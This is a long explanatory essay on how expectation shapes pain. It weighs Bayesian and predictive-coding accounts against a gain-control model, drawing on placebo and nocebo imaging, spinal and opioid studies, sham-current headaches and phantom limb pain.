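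Habermann and Büchel's data also suggest another explanation for the tipping point in Hird and colleagues' experiment. Ratings varied most for medium heat, which may mean that the signal is least precise in the middle of the range. If the same is true of shocks, a forecast of 2 or 8 should most influence ratings of medium shocks, which also differ from the forecast by a medium amount. Ordinary weighting by precision could then produce the tipping point, even if no one rejected the forecast.

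### When vague expectations have more influence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence against the simple model in *Dynamic expectation strength and precision shape human pain perception*. They gave 72 people 160 pulses of laser heat on the back of the hand. One of two shapes appeared before each pulse. One shape preceded strong heat three times out of four, and the other preceded weak heat just as often.

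Most experiments treat an expectation as fixed by the cue, but Li and colleagues estimated how it changed from trial to trial. They calculated it as an average of earlier pain, weighted towards recent trials, and its precision from how little that average had recently varied. The estimated expectations correlated with the ones people reported at 0.67 for the weak cue and 0.85 for the strong one. These correlations overstate the match, because people who tend to give high ratings will do so for both pain and expectation.

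As usual, people in Li and colleagues' study felt more pain when they expected more. But expected pain influenced their ratings less when expectations were more precise, the opposite of what the simple Bayesian model predicts. Its influence was 9.6 points smaller on a 100-point scale for the most precise expectations than for the least precise. The statistical evidence for this interaction was strong, after controlling for the strength of the heat. The researchers suggest that people rely more on their predictions when they feel uncertain.

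The experiment did not manipulate precision directly, so a Bayesian could still explain the result. If pain after the same cue has varied a lot recently, the brain could infer either that its expectation is unreliable or that the signals from the skin are noisy. If it infers that the signals are noisy, it should give them less weight, which would strengthen the effect of expectation, as Li and colleagues found. This explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but it allows the same run of variable pain to strengthen or weaken the effect of expectation, depending on which inference the brain is assumed to have made.

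## Where in the nervous system expectation acts

Pain ratings show that expectation affects what people report, but not where in the nervous system it acts. Expectation might weaken the signal in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, change how the brain interprets a signal that arrives intact, or change only the rating, not the pain. Researchers have tried to find where it acts using reaction times, images of the brain and spinal cord, and drugs.

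### Changed pain or a changed rating

In *Influence of prior information on pain involves biased perceptual decision-making*, Wiech, Vandekerckhove and colleagues (2014) gave 34 volunteers painful electric shocks, either weak or strong, and asked them to say as quickly as possible which they had felt. One cue meant an 80 per cent chance of a strong shock, and another meant a 50 per cent chance. A second experiment, with 22 people, added a cue that meant a 20 per cent chance.

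They analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for "strong" and one for "weak", and the person answers when it reaches either. An expectation could change the drift rate (how fast the evidence moves the total towards a boundary) or move the starting point closer to the boundary for the expected answer. Both make the expected answer more common, but the starting point matters most in quick decisions, so the two produce different reaction times for wrong answers.

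In both experiments the cues moved the starting point, while the drift rate depended mainly on the strength of the shock. The exception was that the drift rate rose when a strong shock followed the cue for a weak one, as if the shock stood out.

This result favours inference over a volume knob on the incoming signal. For an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, the first cue sets the odds at four to one in favour of a strong shock before any evidence arrives, and the evidence then moves the odds up or down. Expectation should therefore change the starting point. A volume knob would change the evidence itself, and so the drift rate. However, studies of other kinds of perception have given mixed results. *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* reports that cues in a visual motion task changed the drift rate as well as the starting point. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues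 (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, concluded that expectation changes the rate and not the starting point.

Wiech and colleagues say the bias they found is part of perception, rather than a change only in what people report, but the model can't establish this. The first cue was right four times out of five, so someone who wanted to be fast and accurate would lean towards answering "strong" after that cue whether or not the shock felt any stronger. A choice between two labels also gives little information about how much a shock hurt.

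Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, while the painful stimulus is still on and before the person rates it. Many regions that respond to pain also respond to much else, including emotion and language, so researchers have built pain signatures, formulas that compute a single score as a weighted sum of activity at many points in the brain. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) closely tracks the strength of a noxious stimulus and does not respond to several kinds of unpleasant event that involve no nociception. The Stimulus Intensity Independent Pain Signature (SIIPS) predicts the part of pain ratings that neither stimulus strength nor the NPS explains.

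*Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) pooled brain images from 603 healthy people in 20 placebo experiments. Painful stimuli changed activity by more than 0.8 standard deviations where their effect was strongest, while placebo treatment changed it by less than 0.2 everywhere. Placebos reduced activity in part of the insula and, on weaker evidence, in the part of the thalamus where the spinothalamic tract ends. An earlier analysis of the same data had found that placebos lowered the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) by 0.08 standard deviations and pain ratings by 0.66. Zunhammer and colleagues conclude that placebos alter nociception, especially in people who report a lot of relief, but that this is unlikely to fully explain the relief.

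The largest single experiment, reported in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* (Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues, 2024), found even less. The researchers tested 392 people from a register of twins in Colorado. They applied the same inactive cream to two sites on the skin, describing it as a painkiller called Prodicaine at one and as a control cream with no effect at the other. In the training that followed, they showed people invented ratings attributed to earlier participants and secretly used weaker heat on the Prodicaine site. In the scanner, both sites received the same heat, as well as painful pressure, which had not been used in training.

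The table compares the effect of the supposed painkiller with that of a real reduction in the stimulus. The figures are regression estimates in standardised units.

| Measure | Heat lower by 1°C | Placebo, heat | Pressure lower by 2 kg/cm² | Placebo, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| NPS | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| SIIPS | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.11 |

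The placebo lowered ratings of heat almost as much as reducing the temperature by one degree did. If it had done so by weakening the incoming signal, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) response should have fallen by almost as much as it does with a one-degree reduction. It fell by about an eighth of that, and the statistical evidence was 23 to 1 in favour of no effect. Even the largest fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval is less than half of what a weaker signal would have produced.

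Reducing the signal in the dorsal horn would also reduce it at every later stage, so these results count against this as the main cause of placebo relief, at least for pain that most people rated as less than moderate. Stronger pain might involve other mechanisms. The results fit an account in which the brain interprets an intact signal differently. That account doesn't have to be Bayesian, because a change in how much the pain matters to someone could produce the same pattern.

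In this experiment, as in the pooled data, people who reported more relief also had a larger fall in NPS response. Placebos might weaken nociceptive signals in some people, but differences in skin sensitivity could also produce this correlation. Anyone whose "painkiller" site happened to be less sensitive would give lower ratings and have a lower NPS response there, even without a placebo effect. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that this problem affects earlier studies too.

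The fall in the SIIPS shows that brain activity differed during the heat, before anyone gave a rating. It is weaker evidence that the pain itself differed, because researchers trained the SIIPS to predict ratings, and it may respond to judging pain as well as to pain. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues leave open whether the fall reflects trivial biases or something with lasting consequences. However, people who expected more from the cream did not have a larger fall, which they take as evidence against a simple wish to please the experimenters.

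Where expectation acts may also depend on how people acquired it. Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, compared 5 experiments that used only verbal suggestion with 11 that added conditioning, such as secretly weakening the heat. Pain relief averaged 9.2 points out of 100 with suggestion alone and 12.2 with both, but the difference shrank to 1.3 points after adjustment for age, sex, baseline pain and differences between studies. Both methods increased activity in part of the prefrontal cortex and reduced it in the insula. With conditioning, activity fell further in the insula and the primary sensory cortex, and relief was more closely linked to the NPS. So a warning from a doctor and a history of painful treatments may work differently, although both would count as priors in the Bayesian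 model. Conditioning doesn't always lower the NPS, though, since Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues used it and found no such effect.

### Predictions and prediction errors in the brain

If the brain uses predictive coding, some of its activity should represent predictions and some should represent errors in those predictions. fMRI is too slow to separate the two. In *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, Geuter, Boll and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for the pattern they would produce when added together. Twenty-eight people saw one of three symbols, which signalled a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of pain, and then felt either painful heat (about 49°C) or harmless warmth (about 45°C).

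The researchers assumed that regions that process pain produce an error only when a stimulus is more painful than predicted. If *p* is the predicted chance of pain, their model for such a region is:

response to warmth = p

response to painful heat = p + 2 × (1 − p)

The experiment found that, in the anterior insula, the error counted for slightly more than twice as much as the prediction.

| Predicted chance of pain | Response to warmth | Response to painful heat |
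|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The anterior insula followed this pattern on both sides of the brain, though the evidence was stronger on the right. As pain became more likely, its response to warmth rose and its response to painful heat fell. Skin conductance and pupil size did the same. For these two measures, the data favoured the model by at least 400 to 1 over both a model based on stimulus strength alone and one that added expectation to strength. People don't choose how wide their pupils are, so expectation had changed more than what they chose to report. But the experimenters did not ask people to rate the intensity of each stimulus, so nobody knows whether the heat hurt less when the insula responded less.

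The posterior insula and the NPS followed only the strength of the stimulus. Büchel and colleagues had suggested the posterior insula as a place to look for the combined pattern, so this part of their prediction failed. Still, the result doesn't rule out predictive coding there. Suppose that a region carries errors in both directions and gives them the same weight as predictions. Its total activity is then:

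prediction + (stimulus − prediction) = stimulus

The prediction cancels out, so in a scan the region appears to respond only to the strength of the stimulus. The same cancellation could hide an effect of placebo on the NPS. The theory is then compatible with the negative results, but only because it implies the same results as a theory without predictions in this kind of experiment.

### Telling an error from a surprise

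Any unexpected event, such as a loud noise or a sudden touch, attracts attention. Psychologists call this quality salience. The anterior insula and the nearby cingulate cortex respond to many novel or unexpected events, so the pattern in the table might have little to do with predicting pain.

A simple salience account, in which the anterior insula responds to the strength of a stimulus plus how surprising it is, gives exactly the same numbers. Painful heat scores 1 for strength and warmth scores 0, and surprise is the probability that the other stimulus would occur. After the 25 per cent symbol, painful heat therefore scores 1 + 0.75 and warmth scores 0.25, as in the table, and the other rows match as well. The two accounts coincide because the error counts for twice as much as the prediction, and Geuter and colleagues found a weight close to that. They did not include this salience account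 among the alternatives they tested.

Geuter and colleagues respond to the general worry about salience by arguing that the brain has to compute an error before an event can surprise it. That may be true, but the anterior insula could still be responding to an error that another region computed. They also checked attention by asking people to press a key when a dot on the screen changed colour, and people were equally fast during warmth and painful heat. This comparison doesn't help much, because the salience account concerns the difference between expected and unexpected stimuli.

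The direction of the prediction error is a better test than surprise alone. Heat that is stronger than predicted should raise the brain's estimate and weaker heat should lower it, but both can be equally surprising. An experiment therefore needs at least three stimulus strengths, so that the medium one can be either stronger or weaker than predicted.

Strube, Rose and colleagues ran such an experiment in *The temporal and spectral characteristics of expectations and prediction errors* (2021). They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp and is fast enough to separate a prediction from a later error. A cue told 29 men whether to expect heat or an unpleasant picture, and how intense it would be. The heat was 42, 46 or 48°C. The cue was right about the type of stimulus in 70 per cent of trials and about its intensity in 60 per cent.

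When the cue signaled stronger heat, rhythms of up to 20 cycles per second grew stronger, beginning about a tenth of a second after the cue. Once the heat arrived, the much faster gamma rhythms weakened in proportion to the size of the error, whether the heat was stronger or weaker than signaled. Activity related to expectation therefore came before activity related to error, as predicted. But the researchers found no activity that tracked the direction of the error, and none that tracked only heat stronger than expected, the kind of error that had matched activity in the insula.

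An error signal without a direction can't correct an estimate on its own, because it doesn't show whether to raise or lower it, so the gamma effect looks more like surprise. However, attention usually strengthens gamma rhythms, so a salience account doesn't predict the weaker gamma found here either. Errors in vision and hearing also go with stronger gamma activity. Strube and colleagues compare their result with memory and language tasks, in which gamma activity increases when a stimulus matches what the person has in mind. On that reading, gamma signals that a prediction was right. This is reasonable, but a theory that fits either an increase or a decrease gets little support from finding one of them. The link to pain is also uncertain. When the researchers left out the mildest heat, which often didn't hurt, the effect of errors remained but the effect of expectation was no longer statistically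 significant.

People also predict when something will happen. In *Temporal predictions shape somatosensory perception*, Strube and Büchel (2026) gave 35 people painful heat or harmless cold after a delay of 0, 2 or 4 seconds. A cue usually announced the correct delay. People rated the heat at 72.2 out of 100 when they expected the longest delay and 70.9 when they expected none. For the cold, the ratings were 22.1 and 20.7. Neither the actual delay nor the difference between the expected and actual delay affected the ratings.

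The last result is evidence against the idea that salience alone makes sensations stronger, because a stimulus that arrives at the wrong moment is surprising, yet ratings didn't rise with the timing error. The experiment gives less support to the Bayesian account. The weighted-average formula doesn't explain why expecting a longer wait should make anything feel stronger. Dread, the usual explanation for stronger pain after a wait, doesn't fit either, because people have no reason to dread harmless cold. Strube and Büchel could fit the result by assuming that expecting a longer wait raises the expected intensity, in what they call an exploratory analysis. The EEG showed an effect of expected timing during the cue but not during the stimulus, when the brain would have to compare the prediction with what happened. The prediction might persist in a form that EEG can't detect.

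The placebo experiment with the twins may also show prediction errors. The supposed painkiller increased the response to pressure in the posterior insula, the thalamus and the midcingulate cortex, although people said that the pressure hurt less. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that the brain predicted less pain, so the same pressure produced a larger error. But people had been trained with heat, so they should have predicted at least as much relief from heat pain, and the placebo did not increase the response to heat in this way. The researchers also offer an explanation without prediction errors, in which fear of pain itself suppresses nociceptive signals and a reassuring treatment may remove some of that suppression.

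### How far down expectation reaches

For a long time researchers had no evidence that placebos affect the human spinal cord. Büchel and colleagues date the first reports to Matre and colleagues in 2006 and Eippert and colleagues in 2009. The 2009 study used fMRI on the spinal cord and found a weaker response to painful heat under a placebo. In 2013, Geuter and Büchel found a stronger response with a nocebo. Colloca describes a 2017 experiment in which Tinnermann and colleagues gave people an inactive treatment with supposed side effects, labelled as expensive or cheap. The expensive label produced stronger nocebo hyperalgesia, along with changes in the connections between the prefrontal cortex, brainstem and spinal cord. A price can affect the spinal cord only through the brain, so this is good evidence that the effect travels downwards.

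Spinal imaging is difficult, and there are few such studies. *Harnessing the power of endogenous pain control mechanisms for novel therapeutics* explains that the cord is small, the magnetic field around it is uneven, and heartbeats and breathing disturb the recording.

The spinal results are also hard to reconcile with the brain imaging. If a placebo greatly weakened the signal leaving the cord, the NPS should fall, but it hardly does. Spisak and colleagues note that the evidence for spinal effects and for opioid release comes only from experiments with conditioning, and they can't tell whether this reflects a real difference or selective publication. The simplest explanation is that expectation can act on the spinal cord, but that this accounts for only a small part of the relief people report. The spinal effect might be larger with stronger pain, or in some people.

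Brainstem circuits can strongly change nociceptive signals in the spinal cord, even without input from the cortex. In the late 1960s, researchers reported that electrical stimulation near the periaqueductal gray greatly reduced pain responses, and later animal experiments traced the effect through the medulla to the dorsal horn (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*). In people, expectation seems to act through the same route. *Forebrain networks driving brainstem pain modulatory circuits during nocebo hyperalgesia* (Crawford, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified connections between the forebrain and the brainstem that accompany nocebo effects. *Direct comparisons of neural activity during placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia* lists the rostral ventromedial medulla among the 20 regions that changed most under a placebo.

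An electrode can therefore reduce pain without any prediction being involved, which is consistent with a volume knob for pain. This doesn't show that the brain normally sets the knob without inference, because an electrode and a prediction could both act on the same mechanism.

### Opioids and cholecystokinin

In 1978 Levine and colleagues proposed that placebos relieve pain by releasing the body's own opioids. Later experiments supported this by showing that the opioid blocker naloxone at least partly prevents placebo relief. This is some of the best evidence that placebos change more than the pain ratings people give.

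Naloxone doesn't show where the change occurs, though, because it acts throughout the nervous system. Büchel and colleagues note that opioids act in nearly every region that transmits or controls pain, except the primary sensory cortex. *The Biology of Placebo and Nocebo Effects on Experimental and Chronic Pain* lists increased opioid activity under placebos in parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, the insula, the amygdala and the thalamus, as well as the periaqueductal gray. Relief that depends on opioids could therefore arise in the cortex without any change in the spinal cord.

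Pain relief that naloxone does not block does not have to come from the cortex either. Henderson and colleagues describe two neighbouring columns of the periaqueductal gray. One relieves pain with opioids and is linked to keeping still when escape is impossible. The other uses the body's own cannabinoids and is linked to fight or flight. When doctors stimulated the periaqueductal gray in patients, naloxone blocked the relief in some studies but did not fully block it in others.

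Nocebo effects seem to depend on a different chemical. Büchel and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Benedetti and colleagues as evidence that these effects work through cholecystokinin, which researchers often describe as an anti-opioid. It acts on the pathway from the medulla to the dorsal horn, among other places. Opioids and cholecystokinin therefore look like separate controls for turning a signal down and up on the same pathway. An inferential theory doesn't predict this division, because Bayes' rule treats expectations of high pain and low pain in the same way. But the theory is compatible with the division, since the rule specifies what the brain computes and leaves the chemistry open.

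### Do opioids signal precision?

Büchel and colleagues propose that opioids in the pathway from the periaqueductal gray to the spinal cord not only dull pain but also signal how precise a prediction is.

The idea comes from experiments on fear learning. If a sound repeatedly comes before a shock, the sound begins to trigger the release of opioids. These opioids seem to affect the prediction as well as the pain, because blocking them with naloxone slows extinction, the process in which an animal hears the sound without the shock and gradually stops fearing it. There is no shock to dull during extinction, so pain relief alone would not explain this effect. Büchel and colleagues suggest that the "OFF" cells in the medulla receive the prediction through NMDA receptors and its precision through opioids. They think dopamine may have a similar role elsewhere in the brain, and they describe the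 whole proposal as speculative.

The proposal has an odd consequence for naloxone. In the example of the man with the burnt hand, the signal from his hand is 40 and has four times the precision of his expectation, so the expectation gets a fifth of the weight. If naloxone halved the expectation's precision, its weight would drop to a ninth.

| The man expects | Pain without naloxone | Pain if naloxone halves the precision of his expectation |
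|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48 | 44 |
| 20 | 36 | 38 |

Naloxone would bring his pain closer to the signal in both cases, so it would relieve his pain if he expected the worst. If opioids only dull pain, naloxone should never relieve it. Real results would be harder to interpret, because Büchel and colleagues believe that opioids both dull pain directly and strengthen the effect of expectation, and the direct effect could outweigh the other. They recommend varying the size and precision of an expectation separately, while blocking opioids or measuring their release. If they are right, naloxone should reduce the advantage that a precise expectation has over a vague one.

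Habermann and Büchel later tested part of this by scanning the second group, of 59 people, in their experiment on choosing the heat. During the heat, activity in the periaqueductal gray was highest when people did not know its strength, lower when they knew it, and lowest when they had chosen it. They cite an earlier experiment that directly varied the precision of people's information, in which activity there was also lowest when the information was most precise.

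So the periaqueductal gray does seem to respond to precision, or to something that changes along with it. But Habermann and Büchel neither blocked nor measured opioids, so their experiment can't show that opioids carry this information. Activity there also fell when predictions were more precise, although one would expect it to rise if it represented their precision. The fall fits another version of the proposal, which Büchel and colleagues mention in passing, in which opioids represent errors weighted by precision. It also fits the simpler idea that a region central to defence is less active when people feel less threatened. Standard scanners can't reliably separate the column that uses opioids from the one that doesn't, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations.

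### Why a spinal effect fits both accounts

Büchel and colleagues see the spinal effects as support for a hierarchy that makes inferences at every level. Such a hierarchy predicts them, because each level sends its predictions to the level below and the dorsal horn is near the bottom. But the view that the brain turns the signal up or down like a volume knob predicts them more directly, because Klein and others say that this adjustment happens in the dorsal horn.

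The burnt-hand example shows how similar the two accounts can be. As before, the signal is 40, the volume knob is at 0.9 after a reassuring message and 1.2 after a frightening one, and the Bayesian estimate gives the expectation a weight of one fifth.

| The man expects | Output of the volume knob | Bayesian estimate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 36 | +20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
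| 80 | 48 | 48 | −40 |

If spinal imaging mainly measures the estimate, both accounts predict a weaker response with a placebo and a stronger one with a nocebo, as the experiments found. But if it mainly measures errors, predictive coding predicts the opposite. Someone who expects relief receives a stronger signal than predicted, so the error should be larger with a placebo than with an accurate expectation. This is a difficulty for the simplest version of the theory, in which the pathway up from the spinal cord carries only errors. Its defenders can reply that the dorsal horn also contains cells that represent the estimate, and that a scan combines the activity of both kinds of cell. They could also say that the brain reduces the gain on errors when it expects relief. The second reply is very close to Klein's view, because by calibration he means reducing the gain on a signal in the dorsal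 horn.

Accurate expectations distinguish the two accounts better than placebos do. If someone correctly expects strong heat, the prediction error disappears but the estimate of strong heat remains, so any spinal cells that carry errors should respond less than they do to the same heat when it is unexpected. If the brain instead only turns the spinal signal up or down, there is no reason to expect that difference unless the warning itself changes the setting, and a frightening warning should then turn the signal up.

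## Can there be pain without a nociceptive signal?

The volume-knob and Bayesian accounts differ most when there is no signal from the body, so a clear case of pain without one would help us choose between them. The cases people often cite include headaches from a fake electric current and pain in a missing limb, but most of them don't clearly show pain without a signal.

### Four different claims

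"Pain without nociception" can mean that someone in pain has no injury, that no noxious stimulus is present, that no nociceptors are firing, or that the spinal and brainstem pathways to the brain are inactive. These conditions are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but any one can be false while the others are true.

| Example | Injury | Noxious stimulus | Nociceptors firing | Pathway to the brain active |
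|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a hot pan for an instant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eating chilli | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A light touch that hurts because the spinal cord has become oversensitive | Healed | No | No | Yes |
| Pain from expectation alone | No | No | No | No |

The painful light touch is a case of allodynia. *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (Vaso, Adahan and colleagues, 2014) explains that in allodynia, touch fibres can cause pain without input from nociceptors. Only the bottom row describes pain without a nociceptive signal.

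Cohen and colleagues deny that pain ever occurs without nociception (the bottom row). They reason that because nociception accompanies and precedes nearly all pain, pain must depend on it. That doesn't follow, because something can precede nearly every pain without being necessary for all of them. They also rely on a 2025 review by the same three researchers, which found no convincing exception. Kerr writes in *Adieu to an aphorism* that one of the three did the literature search.

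In *Pain needs nociception*, Ingraham says the review also uses a broader definition of nociception, which covers parts of the brain. If that definition includes the brain's own pain circuits, even pain caused by expectation alone would count as involving nociception.

The sceptics are right that pain without a nociceptive signal is hard to prove. Ingraham (2023), in *Can the mind create pain?*, points out that a doctor who finds no physical cause may have missed one. But if hardly anyone has checked whether the nerves were sending a signal, the lack of proven cases is not strong evidence that there are none.

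### Headaches from a fake current

Schweiger and Parducci (1981), in *Nocebo*, told 34 college students that an electric current was passing through their heads. There was no current, but more than two-thirds of the students reported a mild headache. The result seemed to be the same whether the instructions stressed that the current caused headaches or stressed a perceptual task and mentioned headache only as a possible side effect.

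That result fits poorly with the Bayesian account, which predicts that a more definite warning will have more effect, although a study of 34 people could easily miss a moderate difference. It also fits poorly with the suspicion that the students were trying to please the experimenters, since those who heard more about headaches had more reason to report one.

Headaches are common, so some students would probably have reported one anyway. Bayer and colleagues (1991) measured how often this happens in *Situational and psychophysiological factors in psychologically induced pain*. They attached volunteers to a sham stimulator and told them that its current could cause a headache. Half reported pain, compared with 25 per cent of people who were not connected to the machine but still had to report any pain. The suggestion therefore seems to have doubled the share of people who reported pain, though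 about half of the reports from people on the machine may have had nothing to do with the supposed current.

Ratings also rose as the experimenters turned up the dial. The Bayesian formula predicts this, since with no signal it gave a pain of 4 for someone who expected 20 and 16 for someone who expected 80. A volume knob could match those figures if the electrodes and a stiff neck together produced a signal of 5, but the knob would have to be at 0.8 when the dial was low and 3.2 when the dial was high. Those knob settings are much further apart than the ones that made the two accounts agree for the burnt hand, but nobody knows how strong the signal from the volunteers' heads was.

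Bayer and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations. They gave one group real pain first, as a standard for what counted as pain, and put another through a procedure designed to discourage deliberate deception. Neither group's reports differed significantly from those of people who had not gone through either procedure. This makes lying less likely, but someone unsure whether a faint pressure counts as a headache may still lean towards yes after hearing that a headache is likely.

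The volunteers who reported pain also had fewer skin responses to tones that signalled an upcoming reaction-time task. Bayer and colleagues describe these volunteers as less attentive to the tones. Perhaps they were paying attention to their heads instead, and most people who search for a sensation in their scalp, jaw or neck will find one.

Anxiety could also lead to reports of pain. *Anxiety in experimentally induced somatoform symptoms* (1993) describes a later experiment with the same kind of deception. Some people rated only their pain, others rated pain and anxiety, and others rated pain and hunger. All three groups reported about the same amount of pain. If people had been recording anxiety as pain because they had no other scale for it, those who could rate anxiety separately should have reported less pain.

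But anxiety and pain rose in parallel during the session. Anxious people often tense their neck and scalp muscles, which can hurt. If that happened here, the false belief about the current would have caused pain through the nociceptors. Ingraham compares this to deciding to hold your hand over a candle, where the pain still comes from the hand. He admits that nobody is sure how tension headaches work, or even whether tension causes them.

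The parallel increase also makes the dial result harder to interpret. If the experimenters always moved from low settings to high ones, the ratings at higher settings also came after more time under the electrodes. Presenting the settings in random order would separate the effect of the dial from the effect of time.

Patients with chronic pain also respond to sham stimulation. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Ciaramella and colleagues, who classified 43 per cent of 86 patients as nocebo responders. Pain rose with each step of the supposed stimulation. Patients who worried more about illness, or who tended to find bodily sensations intense and disturbing, were more likely to respond. But the study had only one group, so we can't tell how many patients would have reported more pain without the sham. The patients were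 also already in pain, so their response could have been an ordinary nocebo increase in that pain.

If we accept that participants felt the pain they reported, the sham-current experiments show pain without an injury or a noxious stimulus. They don't show that the nociceptors in the head and neck were inactive, because ratings and skin responses don't measure nociceptor activity.

### The builder and the nail

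The most famous case of pain without injury comes from a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, which Mind Hacks quotes. A 29-year-old builder jumped down onto a 15-centimetre nail, which went through his boot. The smallest movement of the nail hurt, so the hospital staff sedated him with fentanyl and midazolam and pulled it out from below. When they took off the boot, they saw that the nail had passed between his toes without injuring his foot.

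Mind Hacks argues, plausibly, that the builder had no reason to fake the pain, since he would have wanted to look tough. But the main alternative to pain without a nociceptive signal is that the nail did activate his nociceptors, which can fire without any damage to the skin. A nail wedged between two toes presses on both, and moving it could pull the boot against the foot. The sight of the nail may then have made his brain amplify the signals, as in Klein's version of the story.

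The note is also too short to show how much pain he had. A man who believes there is a nail through his foot will be terrified of anyone touching it, and he or the staff may have mistaken that fear for pain. He had also been given fentanyl, a powerful opioid, so he might have felt little pain at the time of his apparent "miraculous cure" even with a hole in his foot. The case shows that someone can be sincerely wrong about an injury and seem to be in severe pain, but it doesn't show whether his nerves were sending nociceptive signals.

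### When a harmless touch hurts, or seems to

A more controlled approach is to start with a sensation that doesn't hurt and try to make it painful through learning. Hechler, Endres and Thorwart (2016), in *Why Harmless Sensations Might Hurt in Individuals with Chronic Pain*, cite a review of experimental and clinical studies in which harmless sensations became painful after people learned to associate them with something unpleasant. But the effect isn't reliable, since learning did not make weak shocks painful in Harvie and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment.

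When learning does make touch painful without a noxious stimulus, touch fibres still send a signal, and the brain could make the dorsal horn more sensitive to it. Finding out whether the change happened there or later in the pathway would require measuring activity in the spinal cord. The result could fit either account, because amplification alone could make a touch painful if it was strong enough and acted on a pathway that carries both touch and pain.

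Tabor and colleagues mention patients who reported pain when they saw what looked like someone touching their painful limb, although nobody was touching it. The limb already hurt, so there may have been a nociceptive signal for the brain to amplify. The patients may also have flinched and moved the limb.

Another experiment that Tabor and colleagues cite shows how hard it is to rule out a bodily cause of pain. In people whose hands hurt and swelled when they moved them, making the hand look swollen increased both the pain and the swelling, even though the movements were the same. What they saw had changed the tissue itself, and swollen tissue can excite nociceptors. An expectation can therefore cause some of the bodily change it predicts, and an experimenter who controls only the external stimulus will miss this.

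Hypnotists can also suggest pain directly. Schweiger and Parducci cite a 1967 study of headaches produced this way, and Mind Hacks mentions that the psychologist Stuart Derbyshire has used hypnosis to study such pain in fMRI scanners. A scan can help tell hypnotic pain from pretence if people who report it have brain activity that people who only imagine pain lack. But activity in the insula or the cingulate cortex wouldn't show that no signal had come from the body. Testing whether hypnotic pain raises the Neurologic Pain Signature would be more informative. If people reported strong pain and the signature did not change, their pain would at least have occurred without the brain's usual response to nociception.

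### Pain in a missing limb

Van Strien and Hollmann give phantom limb pain as an example of pain that doesn't result from nociception. About 63 per cent of people who lose a limb have it, according to Makin's *Phantom limb pain* (2021). On Tabor and colleagues' account, the brain keeps estimating a threat to the limb because it can no longer test the estimate.

After an amputation, much of the nerve that served the limb remains, and pressing on the stump can cause pain in the phantom limb. Makin describes recordings from the remaining nerves in which electrical activity accompanied phantom pain, whether the pain was spontaneous or provoked.

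Numbing an amputee's stump or its nerves often fails to stop phantom limb pain, which led many researchers to look for a cause in the brain. The most popular theory was that neighbouring parts of the body take over the missing hand's area of the cortex, and that the resulting mismatch causes the pain. Makin argues that the evidence is now against this theory. The cortex keeps its representation of the missing hand. When researchers stimulated the hand area of a patient whose hand no longer sent signals to the brain, the patient felt touch but no pain.

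Vaso and colleagues had a simpler explanation for the failed injections. The cell bodies of the cut nerves sit in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters beside the spinal cord, and can start firing by themselves after their fibres are injured. An anaesthetic injected into the stump doesn't reach them.

To test this, they injected the anaesthetic lidocaine next to the ganglia of 13 people in Albania with leg amputations, whose phantom pain averaged 7.3 out of 10. The pain disappeared in 11 of them and fell by an estimated 60 and 90 per cent in the other two. Eleven people received lidocaine in the spinal canal, most of whom also had the ganglion injection on another day. All of them lost their phantom pain, usually within 5 to 10 minutes. It began to return after two or three hours, at about the same time as control of their legs.

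To guard against a placebo effect, the researchers usually gave the lidocaine without saying when. At other times they announced a pain-relieving injection and then injected nothing, or they injected salt water. These sham injections almost never changed what people felt. One man had lost both legs and had phantom pain on both sides. An injection on the right stopped the pain only on the right, and a week later an injection on the left stopped it only on the left. If the lidocaine had worked by spreading through his blood to the brain, both sides should have improved each time.

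At a hospital in Israel, 15 more people received a much weaker solution, strong enough to stop the ganglion cells from starting impulses but too weak to block impulses travelling from the stump. Ten reported complete relief, four reported 75 to 95 per cent relief, and one reported 50 per cent. Their stumps did not go numb, and they could walk on their artificial legs moments later. This suggests that the ganglia were the main source of the signals.

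These results are a serious problem for the idea that an unchecked expectation keeps phantom pain going. If the pain persists because the brain lacks evidence against it, cutting off the remaining signals should leave it the same or make it worse, but the pain vanished within minutes. The false promises of relief should also have helped at least a little if expectation were the main influence on the pain.

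A Bayesian could answer that a silent nerve is evidence of healthy tissue, because healthy nociceptors hardly fire at rest. The injection would then lower the brain's estimate of threat by replacing a misleading signal of damage with a misleading signal of health. On this account, though, the ganglia were supplying a signal before the injection, so phantom pain would not be an example of pain without one. It would be more like Helmholtz's patch of light, where the nerve really is active but the brain is wrong about the cause.

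The staff in the experiment knew what they were injecting, and no group received only placebos. Despite these weaknesses, in IASP's *Stopping ectopic activity at the DRG*, the pain researcher Lorimer Moseley found the evidence compelling and thought the effect was so large that a double-blind trial might need only ten people. A small trial of a related treatment has since supported the finding. The trials.co registry lists 12 participants, each of whom was to receive both treatments in random order without knowing which was which. Aarhus University (2019) reports that a nerve block with lidocaine can reduce phantom limb pain.

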